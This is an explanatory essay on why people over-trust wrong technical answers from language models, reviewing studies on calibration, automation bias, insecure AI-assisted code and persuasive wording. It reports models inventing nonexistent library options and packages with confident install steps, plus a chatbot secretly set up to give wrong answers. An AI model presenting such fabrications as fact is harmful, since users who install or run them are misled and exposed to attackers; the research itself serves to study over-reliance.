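# Why people over-trust unreliable technical answers from language models, and whether better models will change that

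## What does it mean to over-trust a technical answer?

Over-trusting a language model means believing its answers more than their accuracy warrants. The term comes from research on autopilots and other automation, where researchers have long worried about operators who fail to correct a machine's mistakes. Over-trust is now a risk for anyone who asks a model how a piece of software works, because a wrong answer can be as fluent and detailed as a right one.

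Suppose a programmer wants to count how often each word occurs in a set of documents, ignoring punctuation, and asks a model for the code. The model returns one tidy line of Python that uses `CountVectorizer`, a common tool from the scikit-learn library. The line uses a real feature to skip common English words, but it also sets an option named `punctuation_pattern`, which doesn't exist. This line is a real example from *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026), where one of the automatic checkers missed the mistake. The scikit-learn reference page lists seventeen options for `CountVectorizer`, and `punctuation_pattern` is not among them. The closest is `token_pattern`, which sets what counts as a word, and its default already ignores punctuation, so the invented option was unnecessary.

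The programmer's answer came from a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text by predicting what is likely to come next. It can do this without looking anything up. A chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model trained further to answer questions in conversation, often with a search tool attached. A coding agent is a model that edits files and runs commands over many steps. An agent might run the faulty line, get an error and fix it before anyone reads the result.

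Researchers call the invented option a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) offers a test that separates hallucinations in code from ordinary bugs. An error is an ordinary bug if a perfect debugger could fix it without replacing the thing the code refers to. The debugger could fix a sorting routine that stops one item too early, but it could not fix a call to a module that nobody has written without replacing the module.

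Dasu and colleagues give a worse example than the scikit-learn one. They asked DeepSeek-V3.2, a model with 671 billion parameters, to use a JavaScript package named `dotenv-vault-lite`, which does not exist. The reply included an install command, a usage example, configuration options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models they tested failed on the same request, and 66% of hallucinations across the whole benchmark came with no caveat. They wrote these requests to be impossible, so the figures show what the failures look like but not how often they occur in ordinary work.

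Python rejects an unknown option with an error message, so the programmer discovers the mistake the first time the line runs. Trying out the invented package is riskier, because an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. Often, running the code doesn't reveal the mistake. In 43% of the hallucinations that Dasu and colleagues collected, the code would compile and run, and only the comments or the explanation were false.

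### Trust and reliance

In everyday speech, "trust" refers both to what people believe and to what they do. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which later work still draws on, distinguishes trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. For a model's answers, trust is a person's belief that an answer is right, which they can report in words or as a probability. Reliance is what the person does with the answer, whether they use it, change it or reject it.

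Trust influences whether people rely on a machine, but does not determine it. Lee and See point out that an operator may trust a machine and still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so is not worth the trouble. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments on how people use advice from AI systems, Raees and Papangelis (2026) note that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much. They argue that trust scores do not measure whether people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

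People's actions can also show reliance when nobody has asked them about trust. Adrian Holovaty, who works on a service that turns photographs of sheet music into playable notation, describes a case in *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists* (2025). The service's error logs began to fill with screenshots of ChatGPT conversations containing guitar tablature typed in plain characters. The scanner did not read that format, but ChatGPT had told people that it did. The logs recorded what those people did, but not how sure they were. Some may have been certain the scanner would work, and others may have thought it was worth a try.

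People over-trust a technical answer when they think it is more likely to be right than the model's accuracy on that kind of question justifies. Giving an answer an 80% chance of being right is over-trust if the model gets half of such questions right, but not if it gets 80% of them right. The kind of question matters because accuracy on one kind is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Dasu and colleagues found that models with 80 billion parameters or more hallucinated on 32% of requests for something theoretically impossible and on 61% of requests that involved a plausible but nonexistent package or feature. A programmer who saw such a model turn down an impossible algorithm would therefore learn little about how reliable it is on package names.

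### Four outcomes

Ideally, a reader accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Rejecting a right answer is under-reliance, which wastes available help. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, which is usually measured as the share of wrong answers that people accept.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions of one kind and gets 80 right. A reader accepts 76 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones.

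| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 88 | 12 | 100 |

The reader accepts 12 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 60%. This is how often the reader fails to catch an error. The same reader uses 88 answers in total, so about 14% of the answers used are wrong. That figure also depends heavily on how good the model was. Anyone comparing two studies has to know which of these figures each one reports.

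Now ask the reader for a probability with each answer, and suppose the average is 90%. The model was right 80% of the time, so the reader is 10 points overconfident. This is a fault of calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. (Some experiments also measure a calibration gap: how much further readers' confidence lies from the truth than the model's own internal confidence does.)

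Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average level of trust. A reader who gives all 100 answers an 80% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated on average but has no idea which 20 are wrong. Another reader might give 99% to every right answer and 95% to every wrong one. That reader's average is about 98%, roughly 18 points too high, but they could catch every error by rechecking the answers they rated below 97%. Lee and See call this "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust follows differences in what the machine can do.

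Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, turned discrimination into a number for advice from language models. They take the rate at which people follow good advice and divide it by the rate at which they follow bad advice. A result of 1 means that people follow advice equally often whether it is right or wrong. The reader in the table accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, which gives about 1.6. (Bo and colleagues are stricter about what they count. Their participants answered each question alone first, and the measure uses only the cases where that first answer differed from the model's, since agreement gives no way to see whether anyone relied on anything.)

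The ratio is useful because over-reliance can fall even when the reader gets no better at spotting errors. Suppose the reader in the table becomes suspicious of everything and accepts half as many answers of each kind, 38 right and 6 wrong. Over-reliance drops from 60% to 30%, but the ratio stays at 1.6. About 14% of the accepted answers (6 of 44) are still wrong, and the reader now rejects 42 right answers instead of 4.

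### Automation bias

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, described much of this before chat assistants existed. They call it automation bias, the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite having better information at hand, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. A programmer who pastes in the nonexistent option makes an error of commission. One who asks a model to review some code and looks no further than the three faults it reports risks an error of omission.

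An experiment for NASA shows how large both can be. In *Automation*, Skitka had 80 undergraduates fly simulated flights, half of them with an aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong directives, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew the aid could err and their gauges were always accurate. The aid was still worth having, because students who had it responded correctly to more of the 100 events (about 89 against 84).

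On average, the students underestimated the aid's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, yet they still followed about two thirds of its wrong directives. Over-trust, in the sense of believing the aid is more reliable than it is, therefore does not explain this result. Undergraduates busy steering a simulated aircraft are in a very different situation from a programmer reading one answer at a desk, but both kinds of error also appear in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment in which 120 participants prescribed drugs with computer alerts. Correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8%, and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%.

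People can over-trust a technical answer whether or not they have looked at the evidence. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a person never consults evidence that was within reach, from strong automation bias, in which the person has seen the contrary evidence and defers to the machine anyway. For the strong form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 estimates, about 7%, the experts dropped a sound judgment of their own for a wrong recommendation. Jovchevski and colleagues concede that such a person may simply have lacked confidence, and a sceptic could call that sensible deference. They reply that a person's confidence does not determine whether their trust matches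 what the system can do. That seems right as a matter of definition, but it leaves open how many of the 38 decisions were unreasonable at the time.

### Will trust fall?

Will people trust models less as they learn how models fail, or as the failures get rarer? This is four questions, which can have different answers.

One kind of over-trust concerns average trust, or how likely people think a model's answer is to be right. Researchers can ask about this directly in surveys. It is also the easiest kind to misread, because a change in trust means little unless we compare it with the change in accuracy.

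Over-trust is the excess of trust over accuracy, so it can fall even as trust rises. Suppose the model in the example improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 95, and the reader's average confidence rises from 90% to 97%. Over-trust then falls from 10 points to 2. If the reader's confidence stays at 90% instead, the reader is now 5 points underconfident, because the model's accuracy changed and the reader's confidence did not.

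Discrimination between right and wrong answers may not improve even when the model does. If the reader still accepts 95% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, about 3 of the 93 answers accepted from the better model are wrong, down from 12 of 88. That is a large practical gain, but it comes entirely from the model's improvement.

Blind trust, in the strict sense, means accepting an answer without any check that could have shown it to be wrong. Running the code, reading the source or asking an expert counts as a check, but rereading a confident explanation and finding it convincing does not, because a check has to draw on something other than the answer itself. By this definition, a person can blindly trust a correct answer and come to no harm, and for a throwaway script that may be a sensible way to save time. It is less sensible for reference material, meaning the documentation, encyclopedias,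 answer archives and shared code that readers assume have already been checked.

How much people check an answer need not match how much they trust it. A sceptical programmer with a deadline may check nothing, and a trusting one may run every line out of habit. The content of an answer can also affect checking. Dasu and colleagues asked another model, MiniMax-M3, about a nonexistent package for cleaning user-submitted HTML, and the reply attributed the package to Microsoft. They observe that a false attribution to such a well-known vendor removes the reader's reason to look the package up. A good record may also reduce checking, but more slowly. This is the worry behind automation complacency, in which people check a machine less because it has usually been right, and the prevalence effect, in which inspectors miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare.

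Average accuracy can hide changes in how people check answers. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of when people check a conversational agent's answers, notes that people get similar average accuracy in experiments with language models and with web search, but warns that this similarity does not reflect the risk of over-reliance. The prediction that blind trust will fall as models improve is about checking, but according to Raees and Papangelis, research on how people use AI advice has mostly measured trust.

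## How often do people accept wrong answers from a model?

In experiments, people accept between about 40% and 80% of a language model's wrong answers. The low figure comes from programmers who were asked to judge whether answers were correct. The high one comes from people solving short puzzles with a chatbot that researchers had set up to be wrong about half the time. Only the programmers were dealing with technical answers, and there were just 12 of them.

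### Programming answers in 2023

The best-known figures on technical answers date from the first months of ChatGPT. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2024) put 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, to the free version of ChatGPT, which then ran on the GPT-3.5 model. Two of the researchers checked the replies sentence by sentence, using the human answer that each asker had accepted, as well as documentation and tutorials. They found errors in 52% of the replies, by a strict standard that counted even a single false statement in an otherwise usable reply.

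Among the wrong replies, 54% had a conceptual error, which usually meant that the model had misunderstood the question. Another 36% had a factual error, such as a made-up link, and 28% contained code that did not work (a reply could have several kinds of error). Of the code errors, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were misused or invented library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer reports as soon as someone tries to run the code. The model was also wrong more often on obscure questions, in 58% of replies to the least-viewed questions against 45% for the most-viewed. Readers probably also have the fewest other pages to check against when a question is obscure.

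GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study's counts of its errors are now mainly of historical interest. The other half of the study, on how people judged the wrong replies, may be less outdated.

Kabir and colleagues recruited 11 students and one software engineer, each with three to eight years of programming experience. For each question, participants saw two identically formatted answers, one from ChatGPT and one from a human on Stack Overflow, and rated both for correctness and quality. ChatGPT's answer was wrong on five of the eight questions. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions on average. They could run the code, search the web and read documentation, but could not open Stack Overflow or put the question to ChatGPT.

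Participants in the study by Kabir and colleagues failed to spot the wrong answers 39% of the time, under conditions that should have helped them. Their whole task was to judge the answers. They knew that ChatGPT had written one of each pair, and they correctly identified which one 81% of the time. They had a human answer for comparison, and every participant ran code from at least one answer. So at least some of the time, people checked an answer and still missed the error, rather than simply trusting it blindly. The researchers say people often missed errors when an answer was hard to verify, for example because checking it meant running code in a full development environment or reading long documentation.

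People often quote another result from this study, that participants preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and that 77% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were wrong. Participants preferred the human answer the other 65% of the time, and on average they rated human answers as clearly more correct (4.41 out of 5, against 3.21). The 12 participants produced only 56 pairs of ratings, so 35% is about 20 choices. ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so if participants had chosen between answers at random, about 62% of the ChatGPT answers they chose would have been wrong. With about 20 choices, 77% is not reliably different from that. Still, there is no sign that participants favoured the model's answers when those answers were right.

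Half the participants blamed the errors they missed on their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between how familiar people were with a topic and whether they overlooked errors. I would be cautious about reading this as evidence that experts are just as easy to fool, since a test on 12 people could have detected only a very large effect.

### Code that works but is not secure

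Rating an answer is different from using it, and *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) looked at what people submitted. The researchers gave 47 people, mostly students, programming tasks in which it is easy to leave a security hole. Thirty-three people had an assistant that ran on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 had no assistant. Everyone could search the web.

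On four of the five tasks that the researchers analysed, fewer people with the assistant wrote secure code:

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message with a cryptographic key | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one permitted folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |

On the database task, 36% of the assistant group wrote code that was open to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an ordinary input field. The assistant had often suggested this kind of code. In the group without an assistant, 7% wrote such code (one person out of 14).

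These groups are small, and the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests when it calls the assistant group's code "significantly less secure". When the researchers pooled all the tasks and controlled for security training, student status and programming experience, the difference had a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they analyzed individual tasks in the same way, no effect of the assistant was significant after correcting for multiple tests. The pattern is consistent across four tasks and quite likely real, but 14 people are too few to estimate its size with much confidence.

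Participants also rated the security of their own code. On every task, people with the assistant gave higher ratings on average than people without it. The gap remained among people whose solutions were insecure. On the encryption task, they averaged 3.5 on the rating scale with the assistant and 2.0 without it. This is over-trust, since people with the assistant were more confident even though their code was, if anything, worse.

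Within the assistant group, people who trusted the assistant less tended to write safer code. On the file task, those who wrote secure solutions rated their trust at 1.5, compared with 4.0 for those who wrote insecure ones. Only about four people wrote secure solutions to that task, so the 1.5 is a rough figure. The study can't show whether distrust made people edit more carefully or whether people who knew about security both distrusted the assistant and wrote better code.

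One participant tested a model's code and still submitted an insecure answer. They had asked for code to sign a message and got code that worked except for a missing import. They used the error messages to fix the import, then wrote tests, which passed. The tests checked whether the code signed messages but could not have revealed that it did so insecurely, so the participant was trusting the model on security without checking.

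An earlier experiment, *Lost at C* (2022), is usually cited against these results. It used a less powerful version of Codex and only tasks in C, an older language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Perry and colleagues describe its security findings as inconclusive, and their own C task showed no large difference either. They take this as a reason to test several languages. A simpler explanation for their own result is that participants couldn't over-rely on the assistant's code because they copied none of it on that task, where it often replied in JavaScript or Go when they wanted C.

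Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. The closest recent comparison is *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), in which 44 professional developers worked on security tasks with and without GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people write. Copilot helped them produce working code, especially on the harder tasks. But no one produced a fully secure solution with or without it, even though they all knew the researchers would evaluate security. Many did not realise their code was still insecure.

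This result doesn't replicate Perry and colleagues' main finding. If nobody writes fully secure code even without help, counting fully secure submissions can't show whether the assistant makes code less secure. It also means that the assistant isn't the only cause of insecure code, since security libraries are hard to use correctly. But the result does extend one part of the earlier finding to professionals, who also submitted insecure code with an assistant's help and thought it was secure.

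### Planted errors

Researchers in the programming studies had to work with whatever mistakes the model happened to make. Choosing at random when the model will be wrong makes it easier to measure how a wrong answer changes what people do. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, in three experiments with 1,372 participants and 9,593 answers in total.

Participants answered seven problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people want to say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting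 wrong one on others, each time with a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 did not. Those with access opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed its advice 92.7% of the time if the advice was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People without access solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when the chatbot was right and 31.5% when it was wrong.

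The 79.8% overstates how much the chatbot misled people. The planted answer was the one that many would have given anyway, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong. The drop in accuracy is a better guide to the damage. It was about 14 points over all puzzles with faulty advice, including those where nobody opened the chatbot. If we assume that an unopened chatbot had no effect, this works out at about 27 points on the puzzles where people did consult it. In other words, the faulty advice turned a right answer into a wrong one roughly a quarter of the time that people saw it. (The assumption is reasonable. In the second experiment, people who hardly used the chatbot did about as well as people without one.)

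Having the chatbot also made people more confident, even though about half of its answers were wrong. They rated their confidence at 77.0% on average, compared with 65.3% for people without it. Confidence was not significantly lower among people who happened to get more of the wrong answers. In this study, people who scored higher on a short questionnaire about trust in AI opened the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

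The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. People without a time limit followed 80.3% of the right advice and 74.6% of the wrong advice. Those with the limit followed 67.4% of the right advice and 72.3% of the wrong advice, so they were, if anything, slightly more likely to follow the chatbot when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave found no reliable evidence that time pressure changed how selective people were, partly because they were not very selective to begin with.

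In the third experiment, with 450 people, half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This raised the share of faulty advice they rejected from 20.0% to 42.3%, and the share of correct advice they followed from 87.6% to 92.2%. So people can tell good answers from bad ones better than they usually do, at least on puzzles they can work out for themselves. But this group still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, and solved 45.5% of the puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2% of those where they had no chatbot.

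The same people got both the money and the feedback, so it isn't clear how much each contributed to this improvement. The feedback also let people discover that this particular chatbot was often wrong. A programmer gets similar feedback when code crashes, but not when an explanation is false or a security hole goes unnoticed.

Shaw and Nave define "cognitive surrender" as adopting a machine's answer with little scrutiny. Across the three experiments, they classify 73.2% of the cases in which people consulted a faulty chatbot as surrender. They counted every answer that matched the chatbot's, which would include answers from people who thought hard about the puzzle and fell for the same tempting answer independently. The 73.2% is a sound measure of over-reliance, but it doesn't show how many of those people had stopped thinking.

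### Giving up "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave's participants had to answer, but people at work who don't know how a function behaves can leave the question open. A model's answer may make them less likely to do that. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, with five experiments and 3,132 participants. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these details because few people write about them online, and the model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong.

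In the first experiment, people who could not consult the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a similar experiment with pre-recorded wrong answers, people declined 44% of the questions without the model and 3% with it. The effect also appeared when people did not have to ask for help. They declined 1% of the time when the researchers displayed the model's answer next to the question, compared with 35% without it.

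The extra answers were mostly wrong. Across the experiments without money at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% when they had the model. As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, some people must have given up an answer that was right, or would have been, for the model's wrong one. Wrong guesses on questions they would otherwise have left blank can't explain the drop, because those guesses wouldn't reduce the number of correct answers.

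Of these studies, the experiment that also asked about confidence shows over-trust most clearly. Without the model, and with no money at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 and they got 28% of the questions right, so their confidence closely matched their accuracy. With the model, their average confidence rose to 75.9 and their accuracy fell to 10%.

Financial incentives helped a little. Some participants earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money if they declined to answer. In the first experiment with these payments, people with the model still declined only 2% of the time. Based on the reported averages, they would have lost about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 8 cents for people without the model. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, they declined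 more often, 8% of the time with the model and 41% without it. Paid participants also asked for the model's advice less often and got more answers right, but they were still much less accurate than people who had no model.

Participants trusted the model too much, but the mistake was understandable, because they were applying chatbots' general reputation to a kind of question this one was hopeless at. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this was not sensible delegation to a reliable tool, since the advice was nearly always wrong. The tool was indeed unreliable, but participants did not know which model they were using or that the researchers had picked the questions to make it fail. When the researchers tried the questions on GPT-5.5, Claude and Gemini, those models failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. Someone used to such models could reasonably expect a chatbot to know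 the colour of a football kit.

### Real errors on hard questions

One objection to both sets of experiments is that the researchers arranged for the model to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, used errors that a model made on its own. They collected questions from existing tests of AI systems, including graduate-level science, logic puzzles, fact-finding and reading comprehension. They also included transcripts of an AI assistant, which people had to check for suspicious behavior. They selected the questions on which GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was least confident. Before answering each one, 46 people recruited online saw the model's two most likely answers, with a brief explanation of each. They could also search the web.

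They adopted the model's suggestion 77.0% of the time when the model was right and 61.0% of the time when it was wrong. But the wrong suggestions didn't make them less accurate overall. On questions that the model got wrong, people working alone were right 19.3% of the time, and people who saw the suggestions were right 24.6% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. These were hard questions, and most people would have got them wrong anyway. (The second suggestion was sometimes correct, which probably explains part of the small gain.)

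Even a high rate of accepting wrong answers can do little harm if people would have got those questions wrong anyway. The harm comes on questions they could have answered correctly alone. Xu and colleagues found 15 questions that most people working alone answered correctly, but most people shown two wrong suggestions from the model answered incorrectly. Some were tedious tasks that need patience more than knowledge, and people seem to have used the suggestions as a shortcut. On 18 other questions, most people answered correctly despite seeing two wrong suggestions.

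The table compares acceptance rates from the two studies that report them for both right and wrong advice. The last column gives a simplified version of Bo and colleagues' ratio, in which 1 means people did not distinguish right advice from wrong.

| Experiment | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% | 1.2 |
| Second experiment, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 1.1 |
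| Second experiment, 30-second limit | 67.4% | 72.3% | 0.9 |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 1.1 |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 1.6 |
| Xu and colleagues, hard questions | 77.0% | 61.0% | 1.3 |

Without pay and feedback, the ratio never gets far above 1. People in these experiments noticed some errors, but they mostly decided whether to use the model and then accepted its answer.

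### Applying these rates to everyday technical work

The number of wrong answers people accept also depends on the model's error rate. Someone who accepts 80% of wrong answers would have accepted about 42 per 100 questions from GPT-3.5 at the error rate Kabir and colleagues measured. With a model that is wrong 5% of the time, the same person would accept 4.

It's also unclear whether people would accept wrong answers at the same rate in ordinary use. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, Marcoccia and colleagues' model was nearly always wrong, and GPT-5-mini was wrong on 76 of the 122 hard questions for which Xu and colleagues report accuracy. Frequent errors give people reason to become suspicious, so they could accept wrong answers even more often from an assistant that is usually right. But the researchers chose tempting errors or hard questions, and everyday mistakes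 may be easier to spot. Marcoccia and colleagues note that they did not test whether their result holds for a model that is usually right.

Only the programming studies are about technical work, so the findings on puzzles and film details apply to software by analogy. Perry and colleagues found the same combination of higher confidence and worse results in code, which suggests that it isn't limited to trick questions. But programmers can run code, which should make some errors much easier to catch than false claims about a film. Running it won't reveal the false explanations and comments that can come with working code.

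The stakes were also low, since participants could gain or lose only 10 or 20 cents on a question and nobody had to repair a broken system or explain a mistake to a colleague. Even small payments made people somewhat more careful, so a risk to their professional reputation might make them more careful still. But people at work also have deadlines and dozens of small questions a day, and they give few of those questions as much attention as a participant gives one of seven puzzles.

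There is very little evidence about experts. Xu and colleagues' participants were not specialists in the subjects of the questions, and neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues selected people for expertise. About seven of Perry and colleagues' 47 participants wrote code for a living, as did one of Kabir and colleagues' 12. The main exception is the 44 professionals who used Copilot. They did not do well, but many good programmers are not security experts. None of these studies measured how often experienced developers accept a wrong answer about a tool they use every day.

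## What makes a wrong answer convincing to its reader?

A model's wrong answers are convincing mainly because they look like its right ones. Readers who can't judge the content rely on length, assured wording and citations, which are much the same whether the answer is right or wrong. The evidence that these features make people believe an answer is strongest for length and explicit statements of confidence, such as "I am sure", and more mixed for a confident tone.

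### Judging an answer by its explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much people can tell about an answer from its explanation alone. They showed 301 people a series of questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

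The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which chat users don't normally see. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 1. If the model chose C and its scaled probability was 0.46, the model's internal confidence was 46%. Trivia questions have no letters to choose from, so the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true or false and used the probability of "true".

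They scored both readers and models on calibration and discrimination. To calculate the calibration error, they sorted the judgments into bands by confidence and compared average confidence with accuracy in each band:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{confidence}_m - \text{accuracy}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of judgments in band $m$, and $N$ is the total. The discrimination score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

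| | Model's internal confidence | Readers, ordinary explanations | Readers, wording matched to internal confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
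| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, the calibration gap was 16 points for GPT-3.5 and 14 for PaLM 2, mostly because readers were overconfident. It was only about 2 points for GPT-4o, but GPT-4o was tested on trivia questions instead, so either the better model or the different questions might explain the smaller gap. The discrimination gap was large for all three models (0.16, 0.14 and 0.19). The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, but readers did only a little better than guessing.

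The choice of questions probably exaggerates the readers' overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the model's internal confidence was low, so GPT-4o got 63% of the chosen trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. A reader who knew how accurate the model usually was would have seemed overconfident on these questions. The choice of questions doesn't explain why readers were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

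In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, in about nine words. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average score on this was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word version.

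The explanations in this experiment also began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and readers were more confident when the wording was more confident. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at the judgments in which this wording matched the model's internal confidence, both scores improved for all three models (last column of the table). The researchers chose the cut-offs between "sure", "somewhat sure" and "not sure" to get the best results from the same data, so these figures overstate the improvement. But for GPT-3.5, the average over all the cut-offs they tried was still better than the result with ordinary explanations. People can use information about a model's confidence, but ordinary explanations mostly leave it out.

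All three models are now old, and current ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these. The effect of length depends more on the reader than on the model, so it may well persist with newer models, but this experiment can't confirm that.

### How technical answers are worded

At least in 2023, a language model gave programmers longer and more assured answers than other programmers did. Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions averaged 266 tokens, compared with 214 for the human answers. They also compared ChatGPT's and human answers to another 2,000 questions, using a program that counts words in categories chosen by psychologists.

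ChatGPT's answers scored 21% higher than the human answers on analytical language and 13% higher on confident, influential language. They had 24% more words about causes, such as "because", but 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 13% fewer words that draw distinctions, such as "but". The human answers more often included warnings about risks and side effects.

Words that express certainty, such as "always", did not differ significantly between the two. ChatGPT's assured style therefore seems to come more from leaving out doubt than from expressing certainty. Readers may not notice the difference. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), they take plain statements with no sign of doubt as confident.

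This comparison describes ChatGPT's style, but can't show whether the style misled anyone. For that, Kabir and colleagues interviewed the 12 participants who had rated answers. Seven said that they had missed errors because the explanations seemed logical and insightful and the solutions were thorough and easy to read. Two mentioned how human the answers seemed. Some also liked the model's polite, well-organised style, and one said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something". (Taste varied, since two others preferred the casual style of the human answers.)

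### Why these signs used to work

When a person writes a technical answer, detail and confidence are usually good reasons to take it more seriously, though they don't prove that the writer knows the subject. Someone who doesn't know how a library handles time zones will struggle to write four clear paragraphs about it with a working example. They will probably hedge, keep it short or not answer. If they bluff on a public forum, they also risk an embarrassing correction.

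A model can write four paragraphs about a function that doesn't exist as easily as about one that does. A person would have needed some effort to make up the configuration options and security tip for the invented package `dotenv-vault-lite`. Even faulty code usually looks competent because it rarely contains syntax errors.

"Processing fluency" is how easily people take something in. People tend to judge easy text as truer and its writer as more capable. Steyvers and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Daniel Oppenheimer to support their finding about length, but the study is better evidence for the effect of fluency. Oppenheimer found that writers who used needlessly long words seemed less intelligent because their text was harder to read. A model's explanation can be both long and easy to read, so both effects can make it more convincing.

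Steyvers and colleagues also cite a 1984 study by Petty and Cacioppo that is closer to their own result. People with little at stake were persuaded by the number of arguments, while people with more at stake paid attention to their quality. This suggests that length might matter less to a programmer whose system will break if the answer is wrong than to someone paid a fixed sum to rate explanations. But length can also impress people in professional settings. In a randomised trial on peer reviews, which Steyvers and colleagues also cite, readers found longer reviews more persuasive even though the extra text added no information.

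People tend to assume that a confident speaker knows more, a habit psychologists call the confidence heuristic. A speaker's confidence may also affect how people see themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence that an AI system expressed, and the effect continued after they stopped using the system.

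### Is a confident tone the cause?

The interviews with programmers can't show whether tone causes people to believe wrong answers. A participant who missed an error must have found the explanation acceptable, so calling it "logical" may only restate that they believed it. The model's answers also differed from the human ones in length, tone and structure. A better test would change one of these and keep the rest the same.

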